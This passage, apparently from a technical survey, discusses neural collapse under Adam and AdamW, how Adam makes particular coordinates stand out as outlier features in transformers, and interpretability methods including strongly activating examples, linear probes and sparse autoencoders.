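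Zhao and colleagues prove two theorems about sign descent, a simplified form of Adam. Both assume that the features are fixed and perfectly collapsed, and that only W is trained, starting from zero. With decoupled decay, the signs of the gradient never change, so W approaches a matrix with 1/λ on the diagonal and −1/λ elsewhere. The squared length of the sum of W's rows, in their scaling, rises to (K − 2)²/λ². With coupled decay, this sum grows at first but returns to zero if the learning rate falls on a suitable schedule. It does so because the decay term eventually balances the loss gradient in every entry, and the rows of that gradient sum to zero.

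The paper's summary table reverses these two results, showing convergence to zero for decoupled decay but not for coupled decay. The theorem statements, proofs and abstract all match the version given here, so two rows of the table appear to be swapped.

### Whether AdamW prevents collapse

The row sum is exactly the part of W that softmax ignores. Three classes are enough to see what this means for the theorem on decoupled decay. Apart from the factor 1/λ, the rows of W approach

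(1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1)

The rows of W add up to (−1, −1, −1), so W fails the test. Subtracting the average row from each gives (4/3, −2/3, −2/3) and its two rearrangements, which form an equilateral triangle aligned with the class means. The theorem assumes that the features have collapsed, and the only part of W that doesn't match them has no effect on any prediction.

The same shared part also distorts the measure of mismatch between W and the class means. This measure is the distance between the two matrices after each is scaled to length one, and it is about 1.41 for unrelated matrices. With ten classes, the shared part accounts for 64 per cent of the squared length of the theorem's W, so the mismatch is 0.89. Subtracting the average row from every row of W removes the shared part and reduces the mismatch to zero. Zhao and colleagues did not repeat the measurement on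 their real networks with this correction.

The measurements of the features, which don't depend on W, gave different results. Variation within classes fell by 97.2 per cent from its starting value under AdamW and by 99.5 per cent under Adam. With stronger decay, it fell further under AdamW. The table compares further runs of ResNet9 on Fashion-MNIST. For each optimiser, Zhao and colleagues selected the run with decay that had the smallest mismatch.

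| Run | Variation within classes | Class means' distance from a simplex | Mismatch between W and class means |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD without decay, 2,000 epochs | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.7 |
| SGD, λ = 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Adam, λ = 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| AdamW, λ = 5 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.49 |

AdamW's features in the last row are the most collapsed by both measures. A shared part holding about 23 per cent of W's squared length would be enough to produce the mismatch of 0.49. AdamW's results in the earlier table (0.20, 0.54 and 0.78) are close to those of SGD with no decay. A decoupled decay of 0.0005 shrinks weights by only about 2 to 16 per cent over 200 epochs at learning rates of 0.001 to 0.01, so AdamW had little decay in the mixing experiment. That experiment therefore changed the effective strength of the decay as well as its type.

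The headline claim is broader than the evidence, which shows that AdamW keeps a shared component in W but, with enough weight decay, collapses the features as thoroughly as SGD does. The shared component violates the strict definition of collapse. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this as "partial neural collapse", but they dispute a 2025 finding by Harun, Gallardo and Kanan that AdamW leads to collapse, because the mismatch in that work was around 0.5. Much of this disagreement may be about whether a shared component rules out collapse.

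Optimisers can also change the part of W that matters, the differences between its rows. The theorem's W matches the class means closely because each mean lies mostly along the axis of one unit. If the means point in other directions, taking signs distorts these differences too. Kim, Song and Yun (2026), in *From Geometry to Generalization*, studied a linear classifier on fixed inputs with randomly placed class means. In high dimensions, Adam's rows approach the signs of the class means, which leaves them about 37 degrees from the means. They prove that this lowers accuracy on new data, compared with an optimiser that rescales each row of the gradient as a whole. AdamW's real mismatch could include some of this distortion, which centring W would reveal.

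Later work has mostly accepted the main finding. Rupa (2026), in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, cites the AdamW result as complementary to a finding that too much coupled decay under Adam (0.0005 or more) also prevents collapse. The best Adam run in the table above used a hundred times that amount, so the limit must depend on the network and the training recipe. Rupa's main experiments switched from cross-entropy to squared loss after 200 epochs. With cross-entropy alone, within-class variation stayed above 0.076 for 600 epochs, although the network had fitted its training data by epoch 10.

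*Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (Wu and Mondelli, 2025) proves that, for a three-layer network in a wide limit, any weights with a small loss and a small gradient give nearly constant features within each class. This condition depends only on where training ends, so there is reason to expect the first property under many optimisers.

### What remains inside the clusters

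The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes collapsed features as too lossy for tasks such as dividing an image into its parts or generating new images. Complete collapse would leave only the class labels to interpret. In practice, some variation remains within each class, and it can be informative even when it is tiny.

Sakamoto and Sato give a bound that shows why. If the features are scaled so that the longest has length one, and random noise of variance σ² is then added to each, they carry at most V/(2σ²) nats of information about the input beyond its label, where V is the average variance within classes of the scaled features before the noise is added. For V = 0.001 and σ² = 0.01, the bound is 0.07 bits. With σ² = 0.0001 it is 7 bits, enough to distinguish more than a hundred alternatives. How much a collapsed feature can reveal therefore depends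 on how precisely someone measures it.

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, found that a trained network's collapsed features still held distinctions missing from its labels. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as cats with ships, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels until its features collapsed into five clusters. Within each cluster, the features still formed two smaller groups that matched the original classes, even after 1,000 epochs. The researchers recovered these groups without the original labels and used them to train a linear classifier. It reached over 93 per cent accuracy on the ten-class test set, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained with all ten labels.

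Training did not require the network to tell cats from ships, since both had the same label. Someone who looked only at the largest differences between feature vectors would see the five labels and miss the structure within each one. Subtracting each label's mean feature vector first would reveal this structure, but would not show that the network uses it.

Collapse on the training data may also fail to carry over to new images. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, observed this in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They also found several settings in which more collapse on the training set coincided with worse results on test data or new tasks. A unit that is constant within each class on the training images can still vary within a class on new ones, so we may interpret it differently depending on which set we look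 at.

### Possible collapse in small networks

The functions that Patel and colleagues plotted after joint training were nearly flat over large regions and changed abruptly at class boundaries. This looks like the first property of collapse, but that is an inference, because they did not measure variation within classes. Their network had also reached only 99.3 per cent training accuracy. Papyan and colleagues observed collapse in the terminal phase of training, which they define as starting at 99.9 per cent on small data sets. Tanh units also look flat wherever their outputs are close to −1 or 1, whether or not the features have collapsed.

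Flat regions alone are not enough to show collapse either, because a class can occupy several separate patches of the square, and a collapsed function must have the same value on all of them. The theorem of Min and colleagues doesn't apply here, because classes with curved and interlocking outlines violate its assumption about dot products. A replication could test for collapse by dividing each function's variance within classes by its total variance. The ratio would be close to zero for collapsed functions and well above zero for functions that are flat in patches but take different values within one class.

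## Why Adam favours particular coordinates

Rotating the triangle of class means by 30 degrees changes what every unit responds to without changing any prediction. In real networks, however, individual units often behave differently from other directions in the same feature space. Such units are privileged coordinates, and together they form what the literature calls a privileged basis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes this as a basis in which features are pushed to line up with the units.

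That incentive can come from the network or from the optimiser. A layer applies its activation function, a nonlinearity, to each unit separately, so the network's design favours the directions that correspond to single units. An optimiser such as Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately, so it can favour those directions during training, even in a layer that treats all directions alike.

### Units that the activation function singles out

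ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0). ReLU leaves this unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1). The result therefore depends on the axes along which ReLU acts. Without an activation function, this dependence disappears. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) points out that in a two-layer linear network, a neuron could represent any feature without changing the network's outputs.

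Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that an activation function can determine a network's individual units. They consider two ReLU networks in which, at each of two consecutive layers, an affine map (a linear map plus a shift) turns one network's pre-activation values into the other's. Every unit that the first network uses then has a counterpart in the second that computes the same function up to a constant factor. A unit counts as used if the data fall on both sides of the point where its ReLU switches on and the next layer gives it a nonzero weight. The proof relies on the bend in a ReLU's output where it switches on. An invertible affine map cannot remove this bend, so the two networks must have their bends in the same places.

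The logits are the layer after a classifier's last hidden layer. In the XOR network, h1 never switches off because x1 + x2 is never negative, so only h2 counts as used. The theorem guarantees that units match between networks, but a matched unit need not correspond to a concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* also warns that features often do not line up with privileged coordinates.

### One step in rotated coordinates

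An example with two parameters shows how an optimiser can prefer some axes. Suppose the gradient is (3, 1) and the learning rate is 0.1. Adam's first step keeps only the signs of the gradient, so it moves each parameter down by about 0.1. If we instead rotate the parameters by 45 degrees, take the step there, and rotate back, the first parameter moves down by about 0.14 and the second barely changes.

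| | Gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Step in the original coordinates | (−0.3, −0.1) | (−0.1, −0.1) |
| Gradient after the rotation | (1.41, 2.83) | (1.41, 2.83) |
| Step in the rotated coordinates | (−0.141, −0.283) | (−0.1, −0.1) |
| The same step, rotated back | (−0.3, −0.1) | (−0.141, 0) |

The rotation makes no difference to gradient descent. Adam originally moved both parameters equally, but after the detour it moves only the first.

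Gradient descent is rotationally equivariant, meaning that rotating the parameters by any rotation R rotates each step in the same way. If φ = Rθ are the rotated parameters, the gradient g becomes Rg, so the new step leads to φ − ηRg = R(θ − ηg), the rotated version of the old endpoint. SGD with momentum is also rotationally equivariant. Adam is not, because it squares each entry of the gradient, and squaring the entries after a rotation generally gives a different result from squaring them before it. Among rotations and reflections, Adam is equivariant only under signed permutations, which reorder the parameters or flip their signs.

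### Outliers where theory predicts none

Transformers provide a good test because their residual stream has no activation function of its own. Layers communicate through this stream, a vector for each token, using matrices to read from it and to add their results. We can therefore rotate the whole stream and adjust the matrices to compensate, just as a classifier's final layer can undo a remix of its features. In theory, no coordinate of the stream should be special.

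Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates in large language models held values up to 20 times larger than those in any other coordinate. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates. They counted a value as an outlier if its magnitude exceeded 6. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates had outliers on their test text.

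They also measured the kurtosis of the stream, treating the coordinates of one token's vector as a sample of numbers. If every feature pointed in a random direction, these numbers would follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. A higher value implies privileged coordinates, although a value of 3 does not rule them out. For example, if one coordinate out of 1,280 is 20 times the typical size and the rest follow a bell curve, the kurtosis is about 74. A random rotation spreads that outlier over all the coordinates, so it contributes only about 0.56 times the typical size to each, and the kurtosis returns to about 3. The real model's kurtosis was far above 3 and fell almost exactly to 3 after a random rotation.

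Elhage and colleagues then tested two possible causes. The first was layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each layer uses it. It treats coordinates separately because it subtracts their mean and gives each its own learned scale. They replaced it with a version that has a single scale and does not subtract the mean. The model performed as well as before, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

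The other possible cause was rounding error, since it might help a computer to keep large and small numbers in separate coordinates. Rotating the trained model's stream barely changed its loss of 3.02. The researchers then trained two new models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. One model used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different rotation at each point where a layer read from the stream or wrote to it. Both reached essentially the same loss as the original, and the kurtosis of both streams was almost exactly 3.

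In the model with one shared rotation, the outliers reappeared in the coordinates the layers used for their computations. When the layers had different rotations, only small traces remained. The outliers therefore followed the coordinates in which the layers' weights were stored, and large outliers formed only when many layers shared those coordinates. Adam works in the same coordinates, so Elhage and colleagues provisionally attributed the outliers to it. They did not test this by changing the optimiser, and they allowed for another, unidentified cause.

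### Replacing Adam, and rotating it

Training the same language model with Adam and with SGD tests the hypothesis directly. In a model of 12 million parameters trained on simple children's stories, the kurtosis rises more than 100 above the bell-curve value under Adam but stays close to that value under SGD with momentum. SGD needs about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison and added an optimiser called OrthoAdam. It gives each set of weights a fixed random rotation, rotates the gradient, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. The table shows results for GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. RMSProp is essentially Adam without the momentum average. The SGD runs were eight times as long as the others.

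| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 432.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 302.2 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 17.8 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 13.1 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 43.5 | 26.8 |

OrthoAdam removes the outliers while keeping nearly all of Adam's performance. It differs from Adam only in the coordinates it uses, so this is stronger evidence than the SGD comparison, where the speed and length of training also change. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, Kaul and colleagues reduced the kurtosis from 351.9 to 3.0 on all tokens after the first.

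Those results also depended on two changes to the network. The models in the table used a single scale in their normalisation and a modified softmax in their attention, the part of a transformer that weighs earlier tokens. An ordinary softmax makes these weights add up to 1, so a part of the network with nothing useful to attend to puts most of its weight on the first token. The modified version adds 1 to the denominator, so all the weights can be small. Under OrthoAdam, returning to the ordinary softmax raised the kurtosis from 3.0 to 323.0, and returning to layer normalisation raised it to 188.4.

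Layer normalisation's effect is easy to understand because it has a separate scale for each coordinate. The effect of softmax is harder to explain because it does not act on the coordinates of the stream. Results from Kaul and colleagues' Llama-2 model suggest that attention to the first token and outliers are related, although they treat them as unrelated problems. On tokens after the first, the model's kurtosis was 170.0 with standard Adam and softmax, 169.5 with OrthoAdam alone, 181.2 with the new softmax alone, and 6.9 with both changes. Adam's coordinates cannot be the whole cause of the outliers, since rotating them with OrthoAdam alone barely changed the kurtosis.

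He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, also found that architecture and optimiser both matter. They removed the normalisation layers, made other changes to keep training stable, and compared AdamW with SOAP, which runs Adam in rotated coordinates taken from Shampoo. Their version of kurtosis compares the typical sizes of the units and equals 1 when all are the same. For models with 125 million parameters and the same learning rate, it was:

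| Transformer block | AdamW | SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| With normalisation layers | 61.4 | 5.1 |
| Without normalisation layers | 12.0 | 1.2 |

Both changes helped, and neither made the model worse at predicting text. Increasing Adam's ε, which makes its step sizes more alike, also reduced outliers. In 7-billion-parameter models trained with AdamW, the kurtosis exceeded 600 with normalisation layers and stayed below 10 without them. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) also reports much smaller activations after architectural changes, while still training with Adam.

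These results fit together if the architecture leads the network to produce very large activations along some direction, and Adam aligns that direction with a coordinate. Normalisation with a single scale could then contribute to outliers even though it treats all directions alike. He et al. also attribute extreme outliers to an interaction between the architecture and Adam, but no experiment has shown this mechanism step by step.

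### The same distance, a different solution

Outliers are one sign that Adam depends on coordinates. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, measured how this dependence affects the solution itself. The task was to recover a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from a limited number of random measurements, using a product UVᵀ of two trainable factors as the model. Rotating both factors by the same matrix leaves the product, and therefore the loss, unchanged.

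Singh started training from the original factors, from signed permutations of them, and from dense rotations of them, which mix all the coordinates. The signed permutations and dense rotations moved the parameters almost equally far, by 1.41 and 1.42 times their original length. The experiment used 12 versions of the task, with four dense rotations for each.

With Adam, the signed permutations changed the final matrix only by rounding error, but the dense rotations changed it by 33 per cent of its size on average and by at least 27 per cent in every run. Neither transformation had any effect beyond rounding error with gradient descent or with a version of Adam that divides all gradients by a single shared number. Adam's sensitivity therefore depended on how the coordinates were mixed rather than on how far the parameters moved.

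Rotating the coordinates changed which solution Adam found, but the rotated runs still fitted the measurements and recovered the true matrix about as well as the original runs. Their average error was 0.537, compared with 0.544, and Singh found no systematic difference. The starting values were random and favoured no direction, so no rotation could be better for Adam on average.

Adam's error was nevertheless much higher than that of the version with one shared number, at 0.570 compared with 0.201 in a separate set of runs. To measure how much of this gap came from the dependence on coordinates, Singh made all the weights in each row of a factor share one number, which removes the dependence on rotation but still lets step sizes differ between rows. The error fell to 0.461, closing about 30 per cent of the gap, so most of Adam's disadvantage on this task came from its uneven step sizes.

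Attention has the same symmetry, because it depends on two weight matrices only through their product. Singh trained pairs of small transformers that initially computed the same function but whose matrices differed by a rotation. Under Adam, the paired models diverged after one step, and by the end of training their matrix products differed by 56 per cent. Under SGD, they differed by no more than rounding error would explain.

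A classifier whose last hidden layer has no activation function also has this symmetry, because its logits depend on W and that layer's weights only through their product. This supports the earlier suggestion that AdamW aligned the units of Zhou and Klindt's linear-output networks with single latents.

### Rotated data and the functions a classifier learns

DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, rotated the data instead. For a network whose first layer multiplies the input by a matrix, rotating the inputs amounts to rotating that layer's weights. They trained a ReLU classifier with 200 hidden units on points in the plane, where one cluster belonged to the first class and two to the second. The best boundary between the classes is curved.

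On the original data, Adam learned a bent boundary close to the best one, and gradient descent learned a straight line. Rotating the data by 5.6 degrees mixed about a tenth of each coordinate into the other. Gradient descent's boundary rotated with the data, but Adam now learned a straight line too, and it was worse than gradient descent's.

DePavia and colleagues prove a version of this result for sign descent, the simplified form of Adam. Under their conditions, the gradients of a hidden unit's two weights always have the same sign. Every step therefore changes both weights by the same amount, and in the long run each unit computes a multiple of either ReLU(x1 + x2) or ReLU(−x1 − x2). All 200 units then provide only two different basis functions, whatever the angle of the data. The theorem uses a simpler loss than cross-entropy, fixed output coefficients and no biases. The 5.6-degree experiment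 doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, but its result agreed with the theorem, even when the researchers added biases and trained the output coefficients.

The standard coordinates can also help Adam train faster. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) trained networks with Adam working in randomly rotated coordinates. When the rotation mixed all of a network's weights, training slowed by 16 per cent for a GPT-2 language model and by 96 per cent for a small vision transformer, but hardly at all for a ResNet-50 image classifier. The rotation made Adam's step sizes more uniform, which probably explains the slowdown.

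Training slowed when rotations mixed weights leading into different units, but not when they mixed only weights leading into the same unit. This suggests that Adam benefits mainly from treating units separately. But Adam's usual coordinates are not the best available. When Maes and colleagues chose the rotation from the singular directions of each layer's gradient, GPT-2 trained faster than with no rotation.

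### Large units without concepts

An optimiser can make a unit stand out, so the size of a unit's activations is not evidence that it represents a concept. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) summarises work reporting that a small set of coordinates in language models has values thousands of times above the median, whatever the input. These coordinates act as biases, and removing them makes the model collapse. Kaul and colleagues suspect that outlier coordinates are artefacts of the optimiser, because the same ones stand out on every text.

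A classifier could also have such a unit. Suppose a unit outputs 100 on every image, with coefficients of 0.03 for cats and 0.01 for dogs. It adds 3 to the cat logit and 1 to the dog logit, so deleting it could change many predictions, even though its output doesn't depend on the image. Ranking units by the size of their outputs, or by the effect of deleting them, might put it first. Subtracting each unit's average over the data would reduce this unit's output to zero on every image. The size of a ReLU unit's output is also partly arbitrary, because the coefficients can compensate for any rescaling.

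The kurtosis in these experiments also differs from the one used to look for selective units. It is calculated across units on a single input, whereas a unit's selectivity depends on how its output varies across inputs. The constant unit would raise the kurtosis across units on every image, but its own kurtosis across images is undefined because its variance is zero.

Privileged coordinates can carry some meaning without being outliers. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested the residual streams of 12 language models. For each of several linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is, they found the best-correlated coordinate and checked the correlation on new examples. They then rotated the stream and repeated the search. They left out the first token and some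 others whose enormous activations would have inflated the results.

De Varda and colleagues found that the original coordinates gave higher average correlations than random rotations on all five groups of properties, by 0.018 to 0.054, but a rotation chosen to increase these correlations did far better. When they matched coordinates between different models, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. In a separate comparison of models trained from different random seeds, the original coordinates' advantage was close to zero before training and grew during it. They name Adam as one possible cause but did not compare optimisers. They also stress that a privileged coordinate need not be monosemantic, since it may respond to more than one concept.

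*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) seems to contradict this, reporting that the streams of nine separately trained copies of the language model Pythia-70m differ by what looks like a uniformly random rotation. However, both results could hold, because a difference of about 0.02 in correlation is small enough for the coordinates to be close to random overall but slightly aligned.

### From language models to classifiers

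Most of the experiments on outliers were done on the residual stream of language models, where the activation function does not single out units. The closest equivalent among image classifiers is a vision transformer, whose final layer also reads from a residual stream. In a ResNet, the last features are averages of ReLU outputs, so the units are already privileged whichever optimiser trains them. The tanh units in the peaks experiment are also privileged regardless of the optimiser. Both methods in that experiment trained the hidden layers with Adam, so Adam's bias towards particular coordinates does not by itself explain why their functions looked so different.

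Image classifiers have privileged coordinates. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) found that single units of the classifier AlexNet matched human-labelled concepts better than random combinations of units did. According to *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), units also match between separately trained classifiers more closely than chance would predict, even when the architectures or data sets differ. The activation functions could explain both findings even if the optimiser played no part. De Varda and colleagues note that the units of convolutional networks come much closer to the best possible rotation than the coordinates of language models do, which the activation functions might also explain.

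There is less evidence that Adam adds to this effect in classifiers. He et al. trained an image classifier made of ordinary fully connected layers, on which Adam and SGD learn at similar speeds, and found more outliers with Adam than with SGD. In *S2D*, Chavan, Lele et al. (2026) found that outliers grew from CLIP to SigLIP to SigLIP2, three vision transformers each trained more extensively than the last. They attribute this to prolonged training with AdamW, but the models also differ in their data, and they did not train any of the models from scratch with another optimiser.

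The work of DePavia and colleagues is the clearest evidence that Adam's coordinates can change the basis functions of a ReLU classifier, but it involves only two inputs and a specially designed task. To test this in a larger classifier, one could train one copy with Adam and another with OrthoAdam until their losses are equal, then measure how well each network's units match concepts before and after a random rotation of the features. If the units match concepts better than other directions do only because of the activation function, the rotation should reduce the match equally in both networks. A larger drop in the network trained with Adam would show that the optimiser also contributes.

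## Inspecting learned features when inputs are images or text

A colour map of a function with two inputs needs only 65,536 points at a resolution of 256 values per input. A third input raises that to about 17 million, which a person could still view as a stack of slices. But a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Even with only two values per input, the grid would have 2^150,528 points, each of them an image, and almost all of these images would look like static.

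Plotting a flat slice of the input space doesn't help much, because a plane through three photographs contains only mixtures of the three. Text is even harder to plot because there is nothing halfway between two words. Researchers therefore look at how a feature responds to selected inputs, or fit a simpler model to the features.

### Strongly activating examples

The simplest method is to run many images or texts through the network, record one unit's output for each, and look at the inputs that produced the highest outputs. A person then guesses what these inputs have in common.

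The XOR network shows how the guess can go wrong. For the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), h1 takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2, and h2 takes the values 0, 0, 0 and 1. Both have the same strongest example, (1,1), although h1 adds the inputs and h2 detects when both are 1. Distinguishing them requires the weaker examples, (0,1) and (1,0), where h1 is active and h2 is not.

For this reason, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, show images from the top, middle and bottom of a unit's activation range. Their units come from a sparse autoencoder (described below) trained on the features of a vision transformer. For each unit, they also measured the share of activating images that belonged to the most common class. This share averaged 24 per cent when every activating image counted equally and 42 per cent when stronger activations counted for more. Someone who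 looked only at the strongest examples would therefore overestimate how specialised these units are.

If the collection contains no pictures of what a unit responds to most, the top images will suggest something else. Even when the top images are similar, they don't show which part of them the unit responds to. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) address this in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* with LIME, which fits a simple model around each example to find the image regions or words that activate the unit.

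### Synthesised inputs

Instead of searching a collection, one can construct an input that activates the unit strongly. This is called feature visualisation. It starts from some image, often random noise, and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the unit's output:

x ← x + η∇ₓΦ_j(x)

Backpropagation computes this gradient just as it does the gradient for the weights. The pixel values need limits, because a ReLU unit's output could otherwise grow without bound.

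Like strong examples, the method can fail to distinguish two features. If both inputs of the XOR network must stay between 0 and 1, the result is again (1,1) for both h1 and h2. The method can also get stuck. If it starts at (0.2, 0.2) when maximizing h2, the input never changes because h2 and its gradient are both zero there.

Wong and colleagues say that feature visualisations from ordinary vision models are often hard to interpret, so they mainly show examples from adversarially trained networks. These networks learn from images altered to fool them, and their features tend to match human concepts better. A clear visualisation from one of them is therefore weak evidence about a network trained in the usual way.

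### Linear probes

To use a linear probe, a researcher chooses a concept, labels inputs by it, and trains a linear classifier on the network's features for those inputs. This gives a direction in feature space and an accuracy. High accuracy does not mean that the network uses the information, as Sevetlidis showed by appending style labels to a classifier's features.

A probe can still rule out some explanations. In the experiment with digits and bright pixels, the SGD network's answers on conflicting images matched the digit less often as training went on. The network might have lost its digit features, or the pixel might have begun to outweigh them. Dragutinović and colleagues found that a probe on the last hidden layer could recover both the digit and the pixel throughout training, which supports the second explanation.

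The direction that a probe returns depends on the scale of the features. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, explain this by rewriting the usual penalty on the squared coefficients. Let σ_k² be the variance of the features along their k-th principal direction, and v_k the probe's coefficient after rescaling that direction to variance one. The penalty is then proportional to

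Σ_k v_k² / σ_k²

Using a direction with 25 times the variance incurs a weight penalty 25 times smaller. This biases the probe toward large features, even when smaller ones are more reliable.

Whitening the features first, so that every direction has variance one, removes this preference. In one simulation, Holstege and colleagues gave the probe a small feature that followed the label apart from slight noise, a spurious feature five times larger that agreed with the label on 90 per cent of training examples, and about 2,000 noise features. Without whitening, the probe relied much more on the spurious feature. With whitening, their theorem gives typical contributions to the score of about 0.97 from the reliable feature and 0.02 from the spurious one.

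Whitening the features also keeps remixing from affecting a penalised probe, because two remixed versions of the same features differ only by a rotation once they are whitened. It would therefore help show whether Muon's features in Ruan and colleagues' transfer tests contained more useful information or were only easier to fit.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder looks for meaningful directions in a layer's activations without using labels, so it can find concepts that a researcher didn't think to label for a probe. The method is motivated by superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly.

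The autoencoder takes in feature vectors from many inputs and returns a dictionary of directions d_i, usually many more than there are units. It rewrites each feature vector as

Φ(x) ≈ b + Σ_i a_i(x) d_i

where b is a constant vector. The strengths a_i(x) are the outputs of a ReLU layer applied to Φ(x), so they cannot be negative. If every d_i has length one, the original training objective is the squared error of this approximation plus λ Σ_i a_i(x). The second term makes most of the strengths zero.

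Suppose the dictionary contains directions along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the feature vector is (2, 2). The first two directions would need strengths of 2 each, for a total penalty of 4λ. The third needs a strength of 2.83, for a penalty of 2.83λ, so the autoencoder uses that one. This choice is wrong if the concepts along (1, 0) and (0, 1) happened to occur together, rather than the network having a separate concept along (1, 1). The penalty also lowers the strength from 2.83 to 2.83 − λ/2.

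The top-k variant avoids this shrinkage by keeping the k largest strengths for each input and setting the others to zero, with no penalty.

In the last hidden layer of a classifier, the dictionary has an advantage that it lacks elsewhere. The final layer is linear, so we can apply row w_k of W to the approximation and get

f_k(x) = w_k·b + Σ_i a_i(x)(w_k·d_i) + w_k·e(x)

where e(x) is the part of the feature vector that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Each term in the sum is exactly what one dictionary direction adds to the logit, and the last term is what the dictionary misses. In earlier layers, nonlinear steps come between the features and the logits, so there is no such formula. But the autoencoder is trained without W, so it can spend much of its dictionary on variation that the classifier ignores.

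### Dictionary directions compared with single units

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle of the residual stream of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The autoencoders learned dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million directions. In each, fewer than 300 directions were active per token on average, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. In a sample of ten million tokens, 2 per cent of the directions in the smallest dictionary never became active, compared with 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest.

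One direction responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. To check labels such as "Golden Gate Bridge", the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate from 0 to 3 how well each label fitted the text that activated the direction. They had picked these examples because the directions were easy to interpret, so they then used automated scoring to compare a larger number of directions with the original model's neurons.

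The researchers also changed the strengths of directions while the model ran, and its output changed in ways that fit the labels. But they acknowledge that they had no rigorous way to tell whether the dictionary captures the model's actual computations.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) studies CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. The paper scores each unit by how similar the images that activate it are to each other. A separate network, DINOv2, measures the similarity of each pair of images, and the score is the average of these similarities, with more weight on pairs that activate the unit more strongly.

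To test the score, they showed 71 people pairs of image sets and asked which set's images looked more alike. Each set contained the 16 strongest examples for one unit. The majority answer agreed with the score on 79 per cent of 1,000 questions. Agreement was 56 per cent, close to guessing, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 94 per cent when they differed by more than 0.8.

In CLIP's last layer, about 90 per cent of dictionary units scored higher than the original units even when the dictionary was no wider than the layer. The best dictionary unit scored 0.82, compared with 0.01 for the best original unit. The improvement therefore doesn't require a larger dictionary and must come at least partly from sparsity. Scores rose overall as the dictionary widened to four times the layer's width, then fell.

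Part of this gap probably comes from the score, which rescales each unit's activations to run from 0 to 1. If an original unit's values range from −4 to 4 and cluster around zero, a typical image gets a weight of 0.5, and one with a strong activation of 3 gets only 0.875. The score is then close to the average similarity of random images, however similar the most strongly activating images are. A dictionary unit is zero on most images, so most images get no weight. The original units are also a weak baseline, because this layer doesn't apply an activation function to each unit separately. The ReLU units of a convolutional classifier might do better.

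Reconstruction is less accurate when fewer units are active per image. With one active unit, the dictionary explained 31 per cent of the variance in the features. With 20 it explained 67 per cent, and with 50 it explained 75 per cent, but the units were less monosemantic.

Pach and colleagues also attached a dictionary to the vision part of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. They gave LLaVA a blank white picture and asked for a love poem. As they raised the strength of a unit that responded to pencils, the poem's subject changed from love to pencils. This is evidence that the unit affects the output and that the label "pencil" describes its effect.

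### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that training a dictionary twice gives different sets of directions. If the dictionary described the network's own concepts, the two sets should be much the same. When the researchers paired the directions from two runs, some had close counterparts and others, which they call orphans, did not. Many of the orphans were still interpretable, so a single dictionary misses concepts that another would contain. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a related criticism, that a dictionary can work well without its features being reproducible.

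An interpretable direction may not reflect training. *SplInterp* (2025) cites a finding that dictionaries for transformers with random weights got automated interpretability scores very similar to those of dictionaries for trained transformers. Some directions may be easy to label because of structure in the input data, regardless of what the network has learned. Comparing with an untrained network is therefore an important control.

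Dictionaries are also not always the best tool for changing what a model does. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark cited in *Aligned Training* (2026), even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders at steering language models.

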